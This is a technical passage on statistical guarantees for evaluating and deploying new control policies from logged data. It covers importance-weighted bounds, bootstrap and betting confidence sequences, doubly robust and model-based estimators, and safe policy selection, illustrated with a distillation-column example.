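The proof requires a cap that doesn't depend on the data used to compute the bound. If an engineer tried every cap on the whole log and kept the highest bound, that bound would be high partly by chance. Thomas and colleagues therefore choose the cap using 1/20 of the trajectories. For each candidate cap c, they compute the capped average and variance on this part and use them to predict the bound for the number of trajectories in the rest. They then apply the c with the highest predicted bound to the other 19/20. In his dissertation, Thomas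 sets aside 1/5 instead, reasoning that this wastes at most 20 percent of the data.

An earlier method by Bottou and colleagues skips this step, so its guarantee is only approximate. It sets its threshold at the fifth-largest weight in the same data and treats larger weights as zero. In Thomas's experiments on a small grid of squares, its bounds were lower than those from capping, even when both used the same weighted returns.

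Anderson's bound is sometimes the higher of the two when data are scarce. A plant can compute both and keep the higher one if it uses δ/2 for each.

### Results in mountain car and advertising

Thomas and colleagues compared the four bounds on the 100,000 weighted returns mentioned earlier, which came from a simplified mountain car task with 20 decisions per trajectory. The returns averaged 0.191 and none exceeded about 316, although the largest possible value was over a billion.

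| Method | 95 percent lower bound |
|---|---|
| Capping (the 2015 truncation bound) | 0.154 |
| Anderson | 0.055 |
| Empirical Bernstein | −129,703 |
| Hoeffding | −5,831,000 |

The best cap was about 100, which is lower than some of the observed values. Anderson's result also shows how uneven the data were. With 100,000 trajectories, the method replaces only the highest 0.43 percent of values with zeros, but this lowered the average by 71 percent.

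The risk quantification plot in Thomas's dissertation comes from an advertising test, in which a policy chose between two groups of advertisements over ten visits by the same person. The old policy produced 90 percent of the 100,000 trajectories and a policy that chose at random produced the rest. Anderson's bound could not be used because the data came from two policies. The lower bound for the new policy was 0.00447 clicks per visit, against 0.00432 for the old one, which guaranteed an improvement of about 3.5 percent. The point estimate was 0.00484, an improvement of 12 percent, and the true value was 0.004957, an improvement of nearly 15 percent. Although the lower bound understated the improvement, a company could still use it to justify deploying the new policy, because it was above the old policy's rate.

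The trajectories came from a simulator fitted to company data, so Thomas could measure the new policy's true value by running it for 2 million more trajectories. In the simulation, visitors' habits never changed and the old policies' action probabilities were known exactly. The test is good evidence that the bound can be tight enough to be useful, but weaker evidence that it would have held on the live site.

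The bound needed far more data in the first advertising test, which appeared in the paper that introduced it. Each trajectory had 20 decisions, and the bound took 2 million trajectories to exceed the old policy's return. Hoeffding's bound never rose above −22. The website had hundreds of thousands of visitors a day, so 2 million trajectories was realistic. A distillation column that logs one trajectory per shift, with three shifts a day, would need about 1,800 years to collect as many.

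The later test had half as many decisions and also used a better weighting method, *per-decision importance sampling*. This method weights each reward using only the actions taken up to that point, since later actions can't have affected it. This spares early rewards the extra variability that later ratios would add. The dissertation uses a normalized version that keeps the weighted returns non-negative, as the capping argument requires.

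### Student's t and the bootstrap

The bounds so far are *exact*, the kind that a safe algorithm needs. Semi-safe algorithms use approximate bounds, which assume more and usually give a higher number. The simplest is Student's t,

ρ ≥ X̄ − t × s / √n,

where s is the sample standard deviation and t is about 1.65 for a large sample and a δ of 0.05. For the 10,000 trajectories in the table of caps, it gives 0.56 where the best cap gave 0.38.

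The ordinary bootstrap takes the 5th percentile of the averages from 2,000 resampled logs. Thomas and colleagues use the "bias-corrected and accelerated" (BCa) version, which changes which percentile it takes to correct for skewness in the data and for resampled averages that fall more often on one side of the original average than the other.

In the artificial-data comparison described earlier, BCa stayed near its nominal 5 percent error rate, while the t bound was too cautious with small samples. This is because a sample that misses the rare large values has too low an average, which lowers the bound. When the sample contains too many of them, the average is too high, but so is the standard deviation, which increases the margin subtracted from the average.

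However, these error rates may not hold for real weighted returns. The data came from a gamma distribution with a skewness of 1.4. Thomas and colleagues liken its upper tail to that of importance-weighted returns, but the weighted returns in the ten-step example above have a skewness of about 27.

Thomas also measured error rates on weighted returns from the grid of squares, with 100 trials per setting. The exact bounds were almost never wrong, while the t bound and BCa were wrong about 5 percent of the time. Combining BCa with weighted importance sampling gave the tightest bounds, but its error rate was far too high when the new policy was worse than the old one and the log was small. With a single trajectory, the weight in weighted importance sampling cancels and the estimate is the old policy's return. The estimate moves toward the new policy's value only as data accumulate.

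Thomas argues that this is tolerable because a bound that is too high in this way is usually still below the old policy's performance, so it rarely makes a worse policy look like an improvement. This argument is weaker when the baseline is below the old policy's performance. If the operators' average return is 0.75 but the plant's contract sets the baseline at 0.70, a policy with a true average return of 0.60 could pass because its bound mostly reflects the operators' skill.

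The bootstrap can fail even more badly in the earlier example of two plants with 20-step trajectories. The new policy's expected return at the second plant was about 0.23, but 82 percent of logs with 1,000 trajectories would contain only returns of 0.7. For those logs, weighted importance sampling estimates 0.7 on every resample, so the bootstrap's lower bound is also 0.7. A bound with a nominal error rate of 5 percent is therefore too high at least 82 percent of the time.

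The t bound can also fail when the weights are close to 1 and bad returns are rare. The earlier policy that earns 0.75 but has an accident on one shift in a thousand has a 61 percent chance of having no accident in 500 shifts. In that case the sample has no variation, so the t bound subtracts nothing and gives 0.75, which is above the true value of 0.749. The error in the return is tiny, but the plant learns nothing about its accidents. With a cap of 1, the exact bound would still subtract 0.017.

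### Bounds that stay valid when people keep looking

All of these bounds require a sample size fixed in advance. In practice, operators whose candidate policy narrowly fails in March will want to test it again in June with data from more shifts. If they compute a normal-based 95 percent bound, compute it again after the log has doubled, and deploy the policy if it passes either test, the chance of approving a policy that only equals the baseline rises from 5 to about 8 percent. That chance keeps rising with every further test and would eventually approach certainty.

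A *confidence sequence* is a series of bounds, one for each amount of data, that are all correct at once with probability at least 1 − δ, so the plant can check it after every shift and stop at any time. The most successful way to build one for logged data is to imagine a skeptic who bets against a claim.

Suppose the claim is that the new policy's expected return is v. The skeptic starts with $1. Before seeing each trajectory, the skeptic picks a stake λ between 0 and 1/v, using only earlier data. The trajectory then multiplies the skeptic's wealth by

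1 + λ × (X − v).

Because X can't be negative, this factor can't be either, so the skeptic never goes into debt. If the claim is true, X − v averages zero and the bets are fair. A theorem Jean Ville published in 1939 shows that a bettor who starts with $1, makes only fair bets and can't go into debt has at most a δ chance of ever reaching 1/δ dollars, which is $20 when δ is 0.05. If v is too low, the bets favor the skeptic, whose wealth tends to grow. The lower bound is the smallest v against which the skeptic has not yet reached $20.

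In the earlier valve example, a logged "open" has a weighted return of 2.7 and a "hold" has 0.25. The new policy's expected return is 0.74 and the old policy's is 0.58. A stake of 0.23 is a good choice for betting against the claim that the new policy's expected return is only 0.58. Each "open" then multiplies the skeptic's wealth by 1.49 and each "hold" by 0.92. If 20 percent of the decisions are "open", the wealth passes $20 after about 184 decisions. Rejecting the same claim would take about 430 decisions with Hoeffding's bound and about 100 with a normal approximation.

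The betting method doesn't require knowing the largest possible weight. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (2026), which applies confidence sequences to experiments on the inner workings of neural networks, explains that Hoeffding-type bounds multiply their margin by the largest weight, while betting adapts to how much the weighted values vary. Badly chosen stakes loosen the bound but never invalidate it.

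*Off-policy Confidence Sequences* (Karampatziakis, Mineiro and Ramdas, 2021) applied the method to off-policy evaluation. In this version, the skeptic places a second bet, on whether the weights average 1, which helps when a log has too few heavily weighted records. In 1,000 simulated logs of 100,000 decisions each, the error rate rose toward the permitted 5 percent without exceeding it. Exact bounds usually have error rates far below the permitted level, which is a sign that they waste data.

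They also tested what they call *gated deployment*. The old policy keeps running until the lower bound on the new policy's improvement rises above zero, and then the new one replaces it. The task was to recognize handwritten digits, with a reward of 1 for a correct answer, and the new policy was better by about 0.17. With a δ of 0.01, the sequence showed that it was better after 657 logged decisions, averaged over five runs. A live trial that split decisions between the two policies needed 440. The logs were about two-thirds as efficient as a live trial, and using them avoided running an unproven policy. This was an easy case, since each trajectory had one decision and the old policy had at least a 1 percent chance of choosing each action.

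Waudby-Smith, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Anytime-valid off-policy inference for contextual bandits*, extended the method to old policies that change as they learn. They also built a version for a fixed amount of data. In simulations, its 90 percent intervals were much narrower than those from the 2015 truncation bound, though the researchers caution that the comparison was not comprehensive.

They also showed that the betting sequence no longer contained the true average when the new policy's value changed abruptly after 1,000 observations. They offer a wider sequence that remains valid under such changes, but it bounds the policy's average value so far. For a column whose trays are fouling, that average includes the months when the trays were clean, so it may be higher than what the policy would earn next month.

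Both papers study *contextual bandits*, in which each episode has a single decision. The fair-bet argument also works for whole trajectories, because it requires only non-negative weighted returns with the right average. But neither paper measures how tight the bounds are when the weights are products of many ratios.

### Improvements in 2025 and 2026

Recent work mostly adapts betting to new uses or handles the heavy tail in some other way. *Learning Multi-Agent Orchestration* (2026) proposes replacing the empirical Bernstein bound with a betting bound when deciding whether to accept a changed policy. The betting bound averages the wealth of several skeptics who each keep a fixed stake, so nobody has to find the best stake in advance. The paper describes this bound as often tighter for skewed data such as weighted returns. The lower bound is valid, but two other guarantees in the same theorem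 still need the Bernstein version. *Anytime-valid Optimal Policy Identification* (2026) uses the sequences from Waudby-Smith and colleagues to find the best of several policies while data are still arriving.

*Log-Sum-Exponential Estimator for Off-Policy Evaluation and Learning* (2025) replaces the ordinary average with one that dampens large weighted returns smoothly instead of cutting them off at a cap. Its guarantees can hold even when the weighted returns, X, have infinite variance. They require only that the average of X^(1+ε) be bounded for some ε between 0 and 1, and the error then shrinks in proportion to n^(−ε/(1+ε)). Halving the error takes the usual four times as much data when ε = 1, and eight times as much when ε = 0.5. To calculate an error bound for a particular plant, an engineer would also need an upper limit on the average of X^(1+ε), which can't be determined with certainty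 from the log.

*Pessimistic Risk-Aware Policy Learning in Contextual Bandits* (2026) bounds the whole distribution of rewards, not only the average, using an inequality of the same type as Anderson's. The bound has a separate term for missing overlap, so a user can see how much of the uncertainty more data would remove.

### Are exact bounds too loose to use?

Many practitioners object that exact bounds need more data than anyone has. To show when this is true, the table uses the ten-step example with every return equal to 0.7. It lists roughly how many trajectories a typical log must contain before the 95 percent lower bound reaches 0.65.

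| Method | New policy picks the first action with probability 0.6 | With probability 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| Hoeffding | 23,000 | 76 million |
| Capping, with 1/20 of the data set aside | 1,600 | 300,000 |
| Betting, if the best stake is known | 500 | 150,000 |
| Student's t (approximate) | 260 | 74,000 |

For the policy that stays close to the old one, the objection is only partly right. At three shifts a day, the capping bound needs about 18 months of logs, and the t bound needs about three months. The betting bound needs over five months, and somewhat more in practice because the skeptic has to learn the best stake. For the policy that differs more, even the t bound would need 68 years of logs because of the weights. Whichever bound the plant uses, it would need a smaller change of policy or a different kind of evidence.

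Thomas and colleagues found a similar gap when they used the bounds to search for better policies in mountain car. They could certify an improvement with 900 trajectories using the exact bound, and with as few as 50 using BCa. They defend BCa by noting that medical researchers routinely rely on it, but a typical medical study doesn't multiply its patients' outcomes by weights that differ a thousandfold.

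Waiting for an exact bound also costs money. In the earlier example, a good policy saved $1 million a year and a harmful one cost $50 million. Collecting 1,600 trajectories instead of 260 delays the savings by about 15 months, which costs roughly $1.2 million. On average, waiting is worthwhile only if the approximate test would raise the chance of deploying a harmful policy by more than about 2.4 percentage points. An advertiser with small, reversible losses should usually accept the approximation. The plant, however, can't calculate that increase, because the approximate bound's true error rate depends on the part of the distribution that its log is least likely to contain.

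The case for exact bounds gets stronger as δ gets smaller. With a fixed cap, the data needed for a given margin grow in proportion to ln(2/δ), so moving from a δ of 0.05 to the 1 in 900 that the plant needed in an earlier example only about doubles the data needed. BCa can also produce a bound at 1 in 900, but with 2,000 resamples and no correction, only about two of the resampled averages would lie below it.

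## Tightening the bound with models and value functions

Bounds computed from weighted returns alone leave out most of the information in a log. A plant with 1,000 logged shifts also has about 480,000 records of what the column did in the minute after each decision, and an engineer can use them to predict how it would respond to the new policy. Good predictions can narrow an interval considerably, but using them requires a further assumption about the column or the data. If that assumption is false, the narrower interval may not contain the policy's true performance.

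### Doubly robust estimates

The predictions usually take the form of a *value function*. Q(s, a) is the average total reward that follows if the controller takes action a after observing s and the new policy chooses every later action. V(s) is the average of Q(s, a) over the actions the new policy would take. A hat marks an estimate, so Q̂ is the engineer's prediction of Q.

For single decisions, the *doubly robust* estimator gives each logged record the value

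V̂(s) + w × (r − Q̂(s, a))

and averages these values. The first term is the prediction for the new policy, and the second corrects its error. In the earlier valve example, "open" had a weight of 3 and a return of 0.9, while "hold" had a weight of 0.5 and a return of 0.5. The table shows the results for 100 logged decisions, 20 of them "open".

| Predicted return (open, hold) | Value of each "open" | Value of each "hold" | Estimate | Standard error |
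|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (importance sampling) | 2.70 | 0.25 | 0.74 | 0.098 |
| 0.8, 0.6 | 1.02 | 0.67 | 0.74 | 0.014 |
| 0.1, 1.0 | 2.86 | 0.21 | 0.74 | 0.106 |

The predictions in the second row are each off by 0.1, but they reduce the standard error by a factor of seven, which would otherwise take 49 times as much data. Those in the third row rank the two actions the wrong way round, and the estimate is still 0.74. This is because the prediction enters twice with opposite signs, and the two cancel on average whatever Q̂ is:

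Σ π_old(a) × w(a) × Q̂(a) = Σ π_new(a) × Q̂(a) = V̂.

A poor model therefore makes the estimate less precise but does not bias it, provided that the engineer knows the old policy's probabilities and fits Q̂ on separate data. Jiang and Li, who extended the estimator from single decisions to sequences, point out that the same dataset can be used to train the policy and fit Q̂, but the final estimate needs records used for neither.

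The estimator is called "doubly" robust because accurate predictions also protect it against wrong probabilities. Suppose the engineer believes that the old policy opened the valve 10 percent of the time, when it actually did so 20 percent of the time. Importance sampling then gives an estimate of 1.26. With perfect predictions, the doubly robust estimate would still be 0.74, because the wrong weights multiply errors that average zero. With the second row's predictions it would be 0.80, so being slightly wrong about both the probability and the predictions causes bias.

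For a whole trajectory, the engineer applies the same formula at each step, working backward from the last:

D_t = V̂(s_t) + w_t × (r_t + γD_{t+1} − Q̂(s_t, a_t)),

where w_t is the ratio of action probabilities at step t alone and D is zero after the final step. D₁ is the trajectory's estimate.

Jiang and Li's variance formula shows that even perfect predictions remove only the noise that comes from the old policy's random choice of actions. Randomness in the feed, the weather and the rewards remains, and the weights still multiply it. In the earlier ten-step example, where the new policy picked the first action with probability 0.9, suppose that returns average 0.7 with a standard deviation of 0.2 whatever the controller does, and that all the randomness comes at the end. With 10,000 trajectories, perfect predictions lower the standard error from 0.086 to 0.024. With 20 steps, the standard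 error would be 0.28 even with perfect predictions.

Exact bounds also become harder to compute. The capping argument required nonnegative values, but doubly robust values can be negative. With a weight of 357, overpredicting a return by 0.1 produces a value of about −35, so an exact bound again has to allow for the largest possible weight. Jiang and Li therefore used normal approximations in their experiments on safe policy improvement. With the doubly robust estimator, they accepted good policies more readily than with importance sampling and rejected bad ones as reliably.

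In *Data-Efficient Off-Policy Policy Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning*, Thomas and Brunskill (2016) propose a *weighted doubly robust* estimator, which divides each weight by the sum of the weights at that step. This reduces the estimator's variance, but with few trajectories the estimate is biased toward the old policy's performance, as it is in weighted importance sampling. Thomas and Brunskill argue that this bias matters less when the user has already accepted an approximate bound.

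### Bootstrapping a learned model

An engineer can also simulate the new policy in a model learned from the logs, without using weights. In *Bootstrapping with Models*, Hanna, Stone and Niekum (2016) use such simulations to compute a lower bound. They build a separate model from each of 2,000 bootstrap samples of the log, run the new policy in each model, and take the 5th percentile of the average returns. The method doesn't need the old policy's action probabilities, so a plant whose operators set the valves by hand could use it. A second version bootstraps the weighted doubly robust estimator, using a single learned model for the predictions.

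They tested both on mountain car, with an old policy that acted at random and a new one that reached the goal in about 35 steps. When the log had no example of an action in a given position, the model predicted that the car would stay where it was, which made its predictions pessimistic. In 400 repetitions per log size, both versions needed less data to come close to the true value than bootstrapping importance-weighted returns did. Their bounds were wrong much less than 5 percent of the time, except with logs of only two trajectories.

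The second task tested the effect of using the wrong type of model. A simulated object, whose motion followed a linear equation, had to move around cliffs. One model used linear regression, which could learn that equation. The other used the squares and cubes of position and velocity but not the quantities themselves, so it could never learn the equation correctly. The wrong model's bound soon settled at a value that was too low, and more data didn't help. Hanna and colleagues note that this was the safer direction, since another wrong model could just as well give a bound that is too high. The wrong model also hurt the weighted doubly robust version, which, until the log was large, did worse than weighted importance sampling without a model.

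They also proved a limit on the model's bias. For returns between 0 and 1, it is

bias ≤ 2√2 × √K, where K = average of w × ln(p(H) / p̂(H)) over logged trajectories H.

Here p(H) is the probability that the new policy would produce trajectory H on the real system, and p̂(H) is the same probability in the model. K is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much two distributions differ. To guarantee a bias below 0.04, K must be below 0.0002 for an entire trajectory, or about 0.0000004 per minute of a 480-minute shift. Hanna and colleagues concluded that the limit is too loose to subtract from a bound in practice. It does show which errors matter, because the weight w makes errors count most in situations that the new policy would encounter more often than the old one.

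The method originally came without a proof that its intervals become correct as data accumulate. *Model-based Bootstrap for Offline Policy Evaluation in Tabular Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) proves this for a related procedure in *tabular* problems, where the states and actions are few enough to list. The procedure counts how often each action led from one state to another and uses these frequencies to generate entire new logs under the old policy. It re-estimates the new policy's value from each new log, and the spread of these estimates gives the interval. Because it needs only counts, it can also use fragments of trajectories. The proof requires overlap at each step, in the states reached as well as the actions taken.

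In a small problem with two states and ten steps, the method's 95 percent intervals from 100 trajectories had an average width of 1.36 and contained the true value in 93 of 100 repetitions. Intervals from resampling whole trajectories had a width of 1.53 and contained the true value in 92. The results were worse in a grid world with a cliff, where the old and new policies differed more.

| Logged trajectories | Coverage, generating new logs | Coverage, resampling trajectories |
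|---|---|---|
| 50 | 72% | 93% |
| 100 | 86% | 99% |
| 200 | 88% | 94% |
| 500 | 95% | 93% |

These coverage rates should all be 95 percent. With 100 repetitions, chance can explain a shortfall of two or three percentage points but not one of 23. Narrow intervals were only part of the problem. With 50 trajectories, the intervals were on average 687 points wide, in a task where the penalty for falling off the cliff is 50, and more than a quarter of them still missed the true value. A user can't tell from the proof whether 200 trajectories are enough.

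### Weighting situations instead of trajectories

A different approach avoids the long products in trajectory weights by weighting each situation according to how much more often the new policy would encounter it than the logging policy did.

Suppose the column's level is either normal or high. A normal level turns high in the next minute with probability 0.1. A high level returns to normal with probability 0.9 if the drain is open and 0.1 if it isn't. The old policy opens the drain at one high reading in six, which leaves the level high 30 percent of the time. The new policy always opens it, which would reduce this to 10 percent. Minutes with a high level and an open drain make up 5 percent of the log but would make up 10 percent under the new policy, so their weight is 2. Minutes with a normal level have a weight of 0.9 / 0.7, or about 1.3. No weight exceeds 2, however long the shift. A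 typical shift under the new policy would have roughly 48 high readings, and a trajectory weight is multiplied by 6 at each one, so it reaches about 10³⁷.

The engineer can calculate the 10 percent from the log, even though the log doesn't show it directly. In the long run, the column must enter each state as often as it leaves it, and the log shows how often each action leads from one state to another. This calculation assumes that the recorded state contains everything needed to predict what happens next, an assumption that trajectory weights don't require. If foaming changes how the column responds and nobody logs it, the calculated frequencies will be wrong.

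*CoinDICE* (Dai, Nachum and colleagues, 2020) turned this approach into a confidence interval. The method considers every way of slightly changing how much each logged transition counts, calculates the new policy's value for each, and reports the lowest and highest values. A threshold from the chi-squared distribution, 3.84 for a 95 percent interval, limits the size of these changes. The method doesn't need the old policy's probabilities, but the user must choose features rich enough to represent the value function. The coverage is only approximate. Dai and colleagues also derived a finite-sample version but found that it could be too conservative, so they tested the approximate one.

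They ran 200 repetitions per setting on a slippery grid called FrozenLake, where the old policy's value was 0.24 and the new one's 0.74, and on a simulated taxi with 2,000 states and trajectories of 500 steps. Their intervals were narrower than those from weighted importance sampling, and their coverage was closer to the stated level. On a simulated robot arm, where a neural network represented the unknown functions, coverage fell short, probably because the algorithm didn't find the true optimum. That test was also easy in one respect, because its "true value" was the median result from many networks trained on logged data, so it couldn't reveal any error that all the networks shared.

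*Reliable Off-policy Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Gao and Zha, 2020) criticizes the assumption that logged transitions are independent or nearly so. Data from consecutive minutes on a distillation column are very similar. In the extreme case where every minute of an eight-hour shift carried the same information, a confidence interval computed as if all 480 minutes were independent would be about 22 times too narrow.

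*Doubly Robust Bias Reduction in Infinite Horizon Off-Policy Estimation* (2019) combines state weights and value predictions so that each can correct errors in the other. The estimator is accurate if either the weights or the predictions are.

### Intervals from the Bellman equation

The true value function satisfies the *Bellman equation*, which says that Q(s, a) equals the average immediate reward plus γ times the average value of the next situation and action. In *Accountable Off-Policy Evaluation With Kernel Bellman Statistics*, Feng, Ren and colleagues (2020) start with a large class of possible value functions and discard those that violate this equation by more than chance could explain. The lower bound is the lowest policy value that any remaining function implies.

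For each logged transition i, the violation is

e_i = r_i + γQ(s′_i, a′) − Q(s_i, a_i),

where s′_i is the next state and the middle term is an average over the new policy's choice of a′. Squaring these violations wouldn't work, because ordinary randomness in the column makes individual ones large even for the true Q. Feng and colleagues instead multiply the violations of pairs of transitions and average them:

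L̂(Q) = (1/n²) × Σ e_i × K(i, j) × e_j,

where the sum runs over all pairs and the *kernel* K(i, j) is larger when the two situations are more alike. Random errors in different transitions tend to cancel, while a function that consistently mispredicts similar situations gets a high score.

The resulting bound holds for finite samples and doesn't require the old policy's action probabilities. Its main assumption is that the true Q-function belongs to the chosen class. In tests on a pendulum and a simulated puck on a hill, Feng and colleagues got a narrower interval when they used fewer features to describe the value function. They warn that using fewer features also increases the risk of excluding the true function, and the interval's width doesn't show whether that has happened.

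Wang, Gao and Zha also object that the interval narrows only with the fourth root of the sample size, so halving its width takes 16 times as much data. Their objection about independence is weaker here, because Feng and colleagues prove that their inequality holds for the true value function even when the transitions are dependent.

### Adding synthetic data

A model can also generate as many synthetic trajectories as the user wants, but adding them to the log can produce a narrow interval that misses the policy's true value. *PERRY* (Mandyam, Meng and colleagues, 2025) demonstrates this problem and proposes a remedy. In a sepsis simulator, where the new policy's true value was −0.56, importance sampling on the real data gave an interval 1.58 wide. Adding synthetic trajectories reduced the width to 0.008, and the interval no longer contained the true value. The same thing happened in the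 paper's inventory, robotics and hospital data.

Their method for average performance, DR-PPI, treats the model as a prediction to correct. It trains a generative model on half of the log and simulates the new policy in it many times. It then uses the other half to estimate the model's error:

estimate = average simulated return + average of (w × G − M),

where G is a logged return and M is the model's average return from the same starting conditions. The method then swaps the two halves and averages the results. Like the doubly robust estimator, it remains approximately valid with a poor model because the real data correct the bias, but this again requires the old policy's probabilities.

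DR-PPI's 95 percent intervals contained the true value in 96 to 98 percent of 25 or 50 repetitions. The gain in precision was modest. In the sepsis simulator, the interval was 1.19 wide, against 1.48 for bootstrapped importance sampling. On real hospital records, it was also 1.19 wide, slightly wider than the bootstrap's 1.09. A second method, CP-Gen, gives an interval for one particular starting condition, and its coverage ranged from 92 to 98 percent. Mandyam and colleagues also tested the effect of wrong action probabilities in the inventory problem, where the old policy chose each of 11 actions about 9 percent of the time. When the assumed probabilities were off by 1 percentage point, DR-PPI's coverage fell from 96 to 90 percent, and at 2 points it fell to 82 percent.

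They recommend using the narrower of the DR-PPI and bootstrapped intervals. To keep the stated error rate, a plant would have to choose the method in advance or compute each interval with δ/2.

### A narrow interval that excludes the truth

A simple example shows how a model produces this kind of error. Suppose a plant logs 10,000 separate hours, each with a single steam setting. The operators use settings 1 and 2 equally often, with average returns of 0.60 and 0.70. In 1 percent of hours they use setting 3, which spoils some of the product and returns 0.50 on average. Within each setting, hourly returns have a standard deviation of 0.1. A new policy would always use setting 3, and the baseline is 0.70.

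An engineer models the return as a linear function of the steam setting. The 100 hours of data at setting 3 barely affect the fitted line, which predicts a return of 0.772 for the new policy.

| Method | 95 percent interval | Contains the true value of 0.50? |
|---|---|---|
| Bootstrap of the straight-line model | 0.765 to 0.780 | No |
| Doubly robust, same line fitted on separate data | 0.44 to 0.56 | Yes |

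The model's interval is seven times narrower and lies entirely above the baseline, so the plant would deploy a harmful policy. With 100,000 hours of logs, the interval would shrink to between about 0.770 and 0.775. The bootstrap doesn't detect the error in the fitted line because it measures only how much the line would vary from one log to another, and every log gives nearly the same line.

### Testing the method where the answer is known

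Testing the model on held-out data can reveal the problem only if the engineer checks the right situations. The line's typical error across all held-out hours is 0.104, barely above the unavoidable 0.100. Hanna and colleagues recommend importance-weighting this test error, which in the example leaves only the hours at setting 3, where the typical error is 0.29.

Another good test is to evaluate a policy whose performance is already known. That policy should differ from the old one in the same way the new one does. The straight line would pass a test on the old policy perfectly, because least squares makes the line's average prediction equal the average logged return. Suppose an earlier controller split its time between settings 2 and 3 and earned 0.60 on average. The line predicts 0.73 for it, which exposes the error. Logs from before and after a past change of controller are ideal for this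 test, if the column itself stayed the same.

Mandyam and colleagues built such a test from hospital records by treating patients who received lower potassium doses as the log and those who received higher doses as the target. They used the higher-dose group's actual outcomes as the target's true value. This check is rough because the patients who receive higher doses may differ from those who receive lower ones.

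One success is weak evidence that a method's intervals are reliable, because a method whose intervals miss 30 percent of the time would still pass a single test 70 percent of the time. It would pass five independent tests in a row 17 percent of the time. A plant with few past controllers can add tests on simulators built by engineers, where it can measure any policy's true return.

It also helps to compare methods that rely on different assumptions. In the steam example, the two intervals don't overlap, which is a strong sign that at least one is wrong. Feng and colleagues' method can also check an existing value function. If the function's estimate falls outside the Bellman interval, the method calculates the smallest correction that would make the function consistent with the log.

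Hanna and colleagues recommend an exact bound from weighted returns when safety is critical and there is enough data, and the weighted doubly robust bootstrap when the model's quality is unknown. They reserve the model-based bootstrap for models that predict held-out data well, and for cases where the weights are mostly zero or unavailable, for example because the policy that produced the logs is unknown.

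| Method | What the user must know or assume | Validity | Long horizons | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted returns alone | Old policy's probabilities | Exact or approximate | Weights grow exponentially | Interval too wide to use |
| Doubly robust | Old policy's probabilities, separate data for predictions | Usually approximate | Weights still multiply the remaining noise | Probabilities and predictions both wrong |
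| Model-based bootstrap | A type of model that can represent the plant | Approximate | No weights, but prediction errors accumulate | Narrow interval around the wrong value |
| CoinDICE | Complete state, nearly independent transitions, adequate features | Usually approximate | Avoids products of weights | Correlated data or a failed optimization |
| Kernel Bellman | Complete state, true value function in the chosen class | Exact if the assumptions hold | Avoids products of weights, but widens | Class that excludes the true function |
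| DR-PPI | Old policy's probabilities | Approximate | Correction still uses trajectory weights | Little gain over importance sampling |

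## Choosing a new policy without invalidating its guarantee

The bounds described so far apply to a single policy chosen without looking at the data used to compute the bound. Vendors rarely choose a policy that way, because their learning algorithms repeatedly score a policy on the log and adjust it, often thousands of times. If the plant then computes a bound for the selected policy from the same log, that bound can be wrong far more often than δ allows.

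### How a search raises the error rate

Thomas and colleagues show that the problem arises with just two policies. Suppose both are worse than the baseline, and the plant tests each on the whole log and deploys one that passes. Each test has a probability of up to δ of passing its policy by mistake, and one mistake is enough to put a bad policy into service. The plant's error rate can therefore approach 2δ, or 10 percent when δ is 0.05. Statisticians call this the *multiple testing* problem, and it is closely related to the optimizer's curse, which inflates the estimated return of the selected policy.

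The usual remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which tests each of k candidates at δ/k. The table shows how fast the error rate grows without the correction, and how much more data the correction requires for the same margin. The table assumes that every candidate is just below the baseline and that the errors are independent and normally distributed.

| Candidates tested | Chance that at least one passes at δ = 0.05 | Data needed with the correction |
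|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 1× |
| 2 | 10% | 1.4× |
| 20 | 64% | 2.9× |
| 1,000 | almost 100% | 5.6× |

The correction is surprisingly small, but it works only if the plant fixes the list of candidates before anyone looks at the data. A search creates each candidate in response to earlier scores, so k would have to count every policy the search could have reached, which for a neural network is practically unlimited. Candidates from one search also resemble each other and share a log, so the true error rate is lower than the rate in the table. Nobody can calculate how much lower, so a plant can't use the difference in a guarantee.

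### One candidate and one test

*High Confidence Policy Improvement*, the 2015 method of Thomas and colleagues, lets the search run freely on one part of the log and keeps the rest for a single test:

1. Put one-fifth of the trajectories in a search set and four-fifths in a test set.
2. Use the search set to pick one candidate policy.
3. Compute the candidate's lower bound from the test set.
4. Return the candidate if the bound reaches the baseline, and otherwise return "no solution found".

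The search may try millions of policies without affecting the guarantee, because the test set isn't used to choose the candidate. The algorithm is safe with an exact bound and semi-safe with an approximate one. Splitting the log makes the final margin about 12 percent wider than it would be with the whole log.

Any learning algorithm could pick the candidate, but one that only maximizes return will often pick a policy that fails the test. Thomas and colleagues therefore predict the test's result during the search. For each policy, they use the search set to estimate what the lower bound would be with as many trajectories as the test set contains. Among the policies they predict will pass, they choose the one with the highest estimated return. If they expect none to pass, they choose the one with the highest predicted bound.

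Suppose a plant has a baseline return of 0.70 and 1,000 logged shifts, with 200 used for the search and 800 for the test. One policy has an estimated return of 0.80, but its predicted lower bound is only 0.66 because it often takes actions that are rare in the log. Another has an estimated return of 0.74 and a predicted lower bound of 0.71. The search selects the second policy because the first would probably fail the test, leaving the plant with its old controller.

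A vendor whose candidate fails will be tempted to adjust it and try again on the same 800 shifts. That would bring back the multiple testing problem, and the second candidate would also depend on the first test's result. The plant can prevent this by giving the vendor only the 200 search shifts and running the test itself. If it wants to allow two attempts, it can decide in advance to test each at δ = 0.025 and tell the vendor only whether the first passed.

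Researchers have also used this design to fine-tune language models. Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints*, train a model to be helpful, then test on held-out prompts whether the average harmfulness of its answers is below a limit. During training they inflate the margin so that the model is more likely to pass the test. With a δ of 0.1, none of 30 trials returned a model that exceeded the limit. However, a second learned model scores the harmfulness, so the guarantee covers that model's scores and not harm as people would judge it. The guarantee also assumes that users' prompts won't change.

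### Keeping the candidate close to the old policy

With a small search set, a flexible search tends to find a policy that looks excellent on those few trajectories and then fails the test. The test still protects the plant, but the plant gains nothing from the exercise. Thomas and colleagues reduce this overfitting by limiting how far the candidate can move from the old policy. They search only among mixtures,

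π_mix(a|s) = α × π(a|s) + (1 − α) × π_old(a|s),

where π can be any policy and α is between 0 and 1. If the old policy opens the drain valve with probability 0.4 and α is 0.5, the mixture must open it with a probability between 0.2 and 0.7.

Mixing also makes the importance weights less extreme. In the earlier ten-step example, 10,000 logged trajectories were worth only 71 from the new policy. A mixture with α = 0.25 picks the first action with probability 0.6 instead of 0.9, and the same logs are worth 6,756 trajectories from that mixture. As with the mixed sepsis policy, the plant must then deploy the mixture itself.

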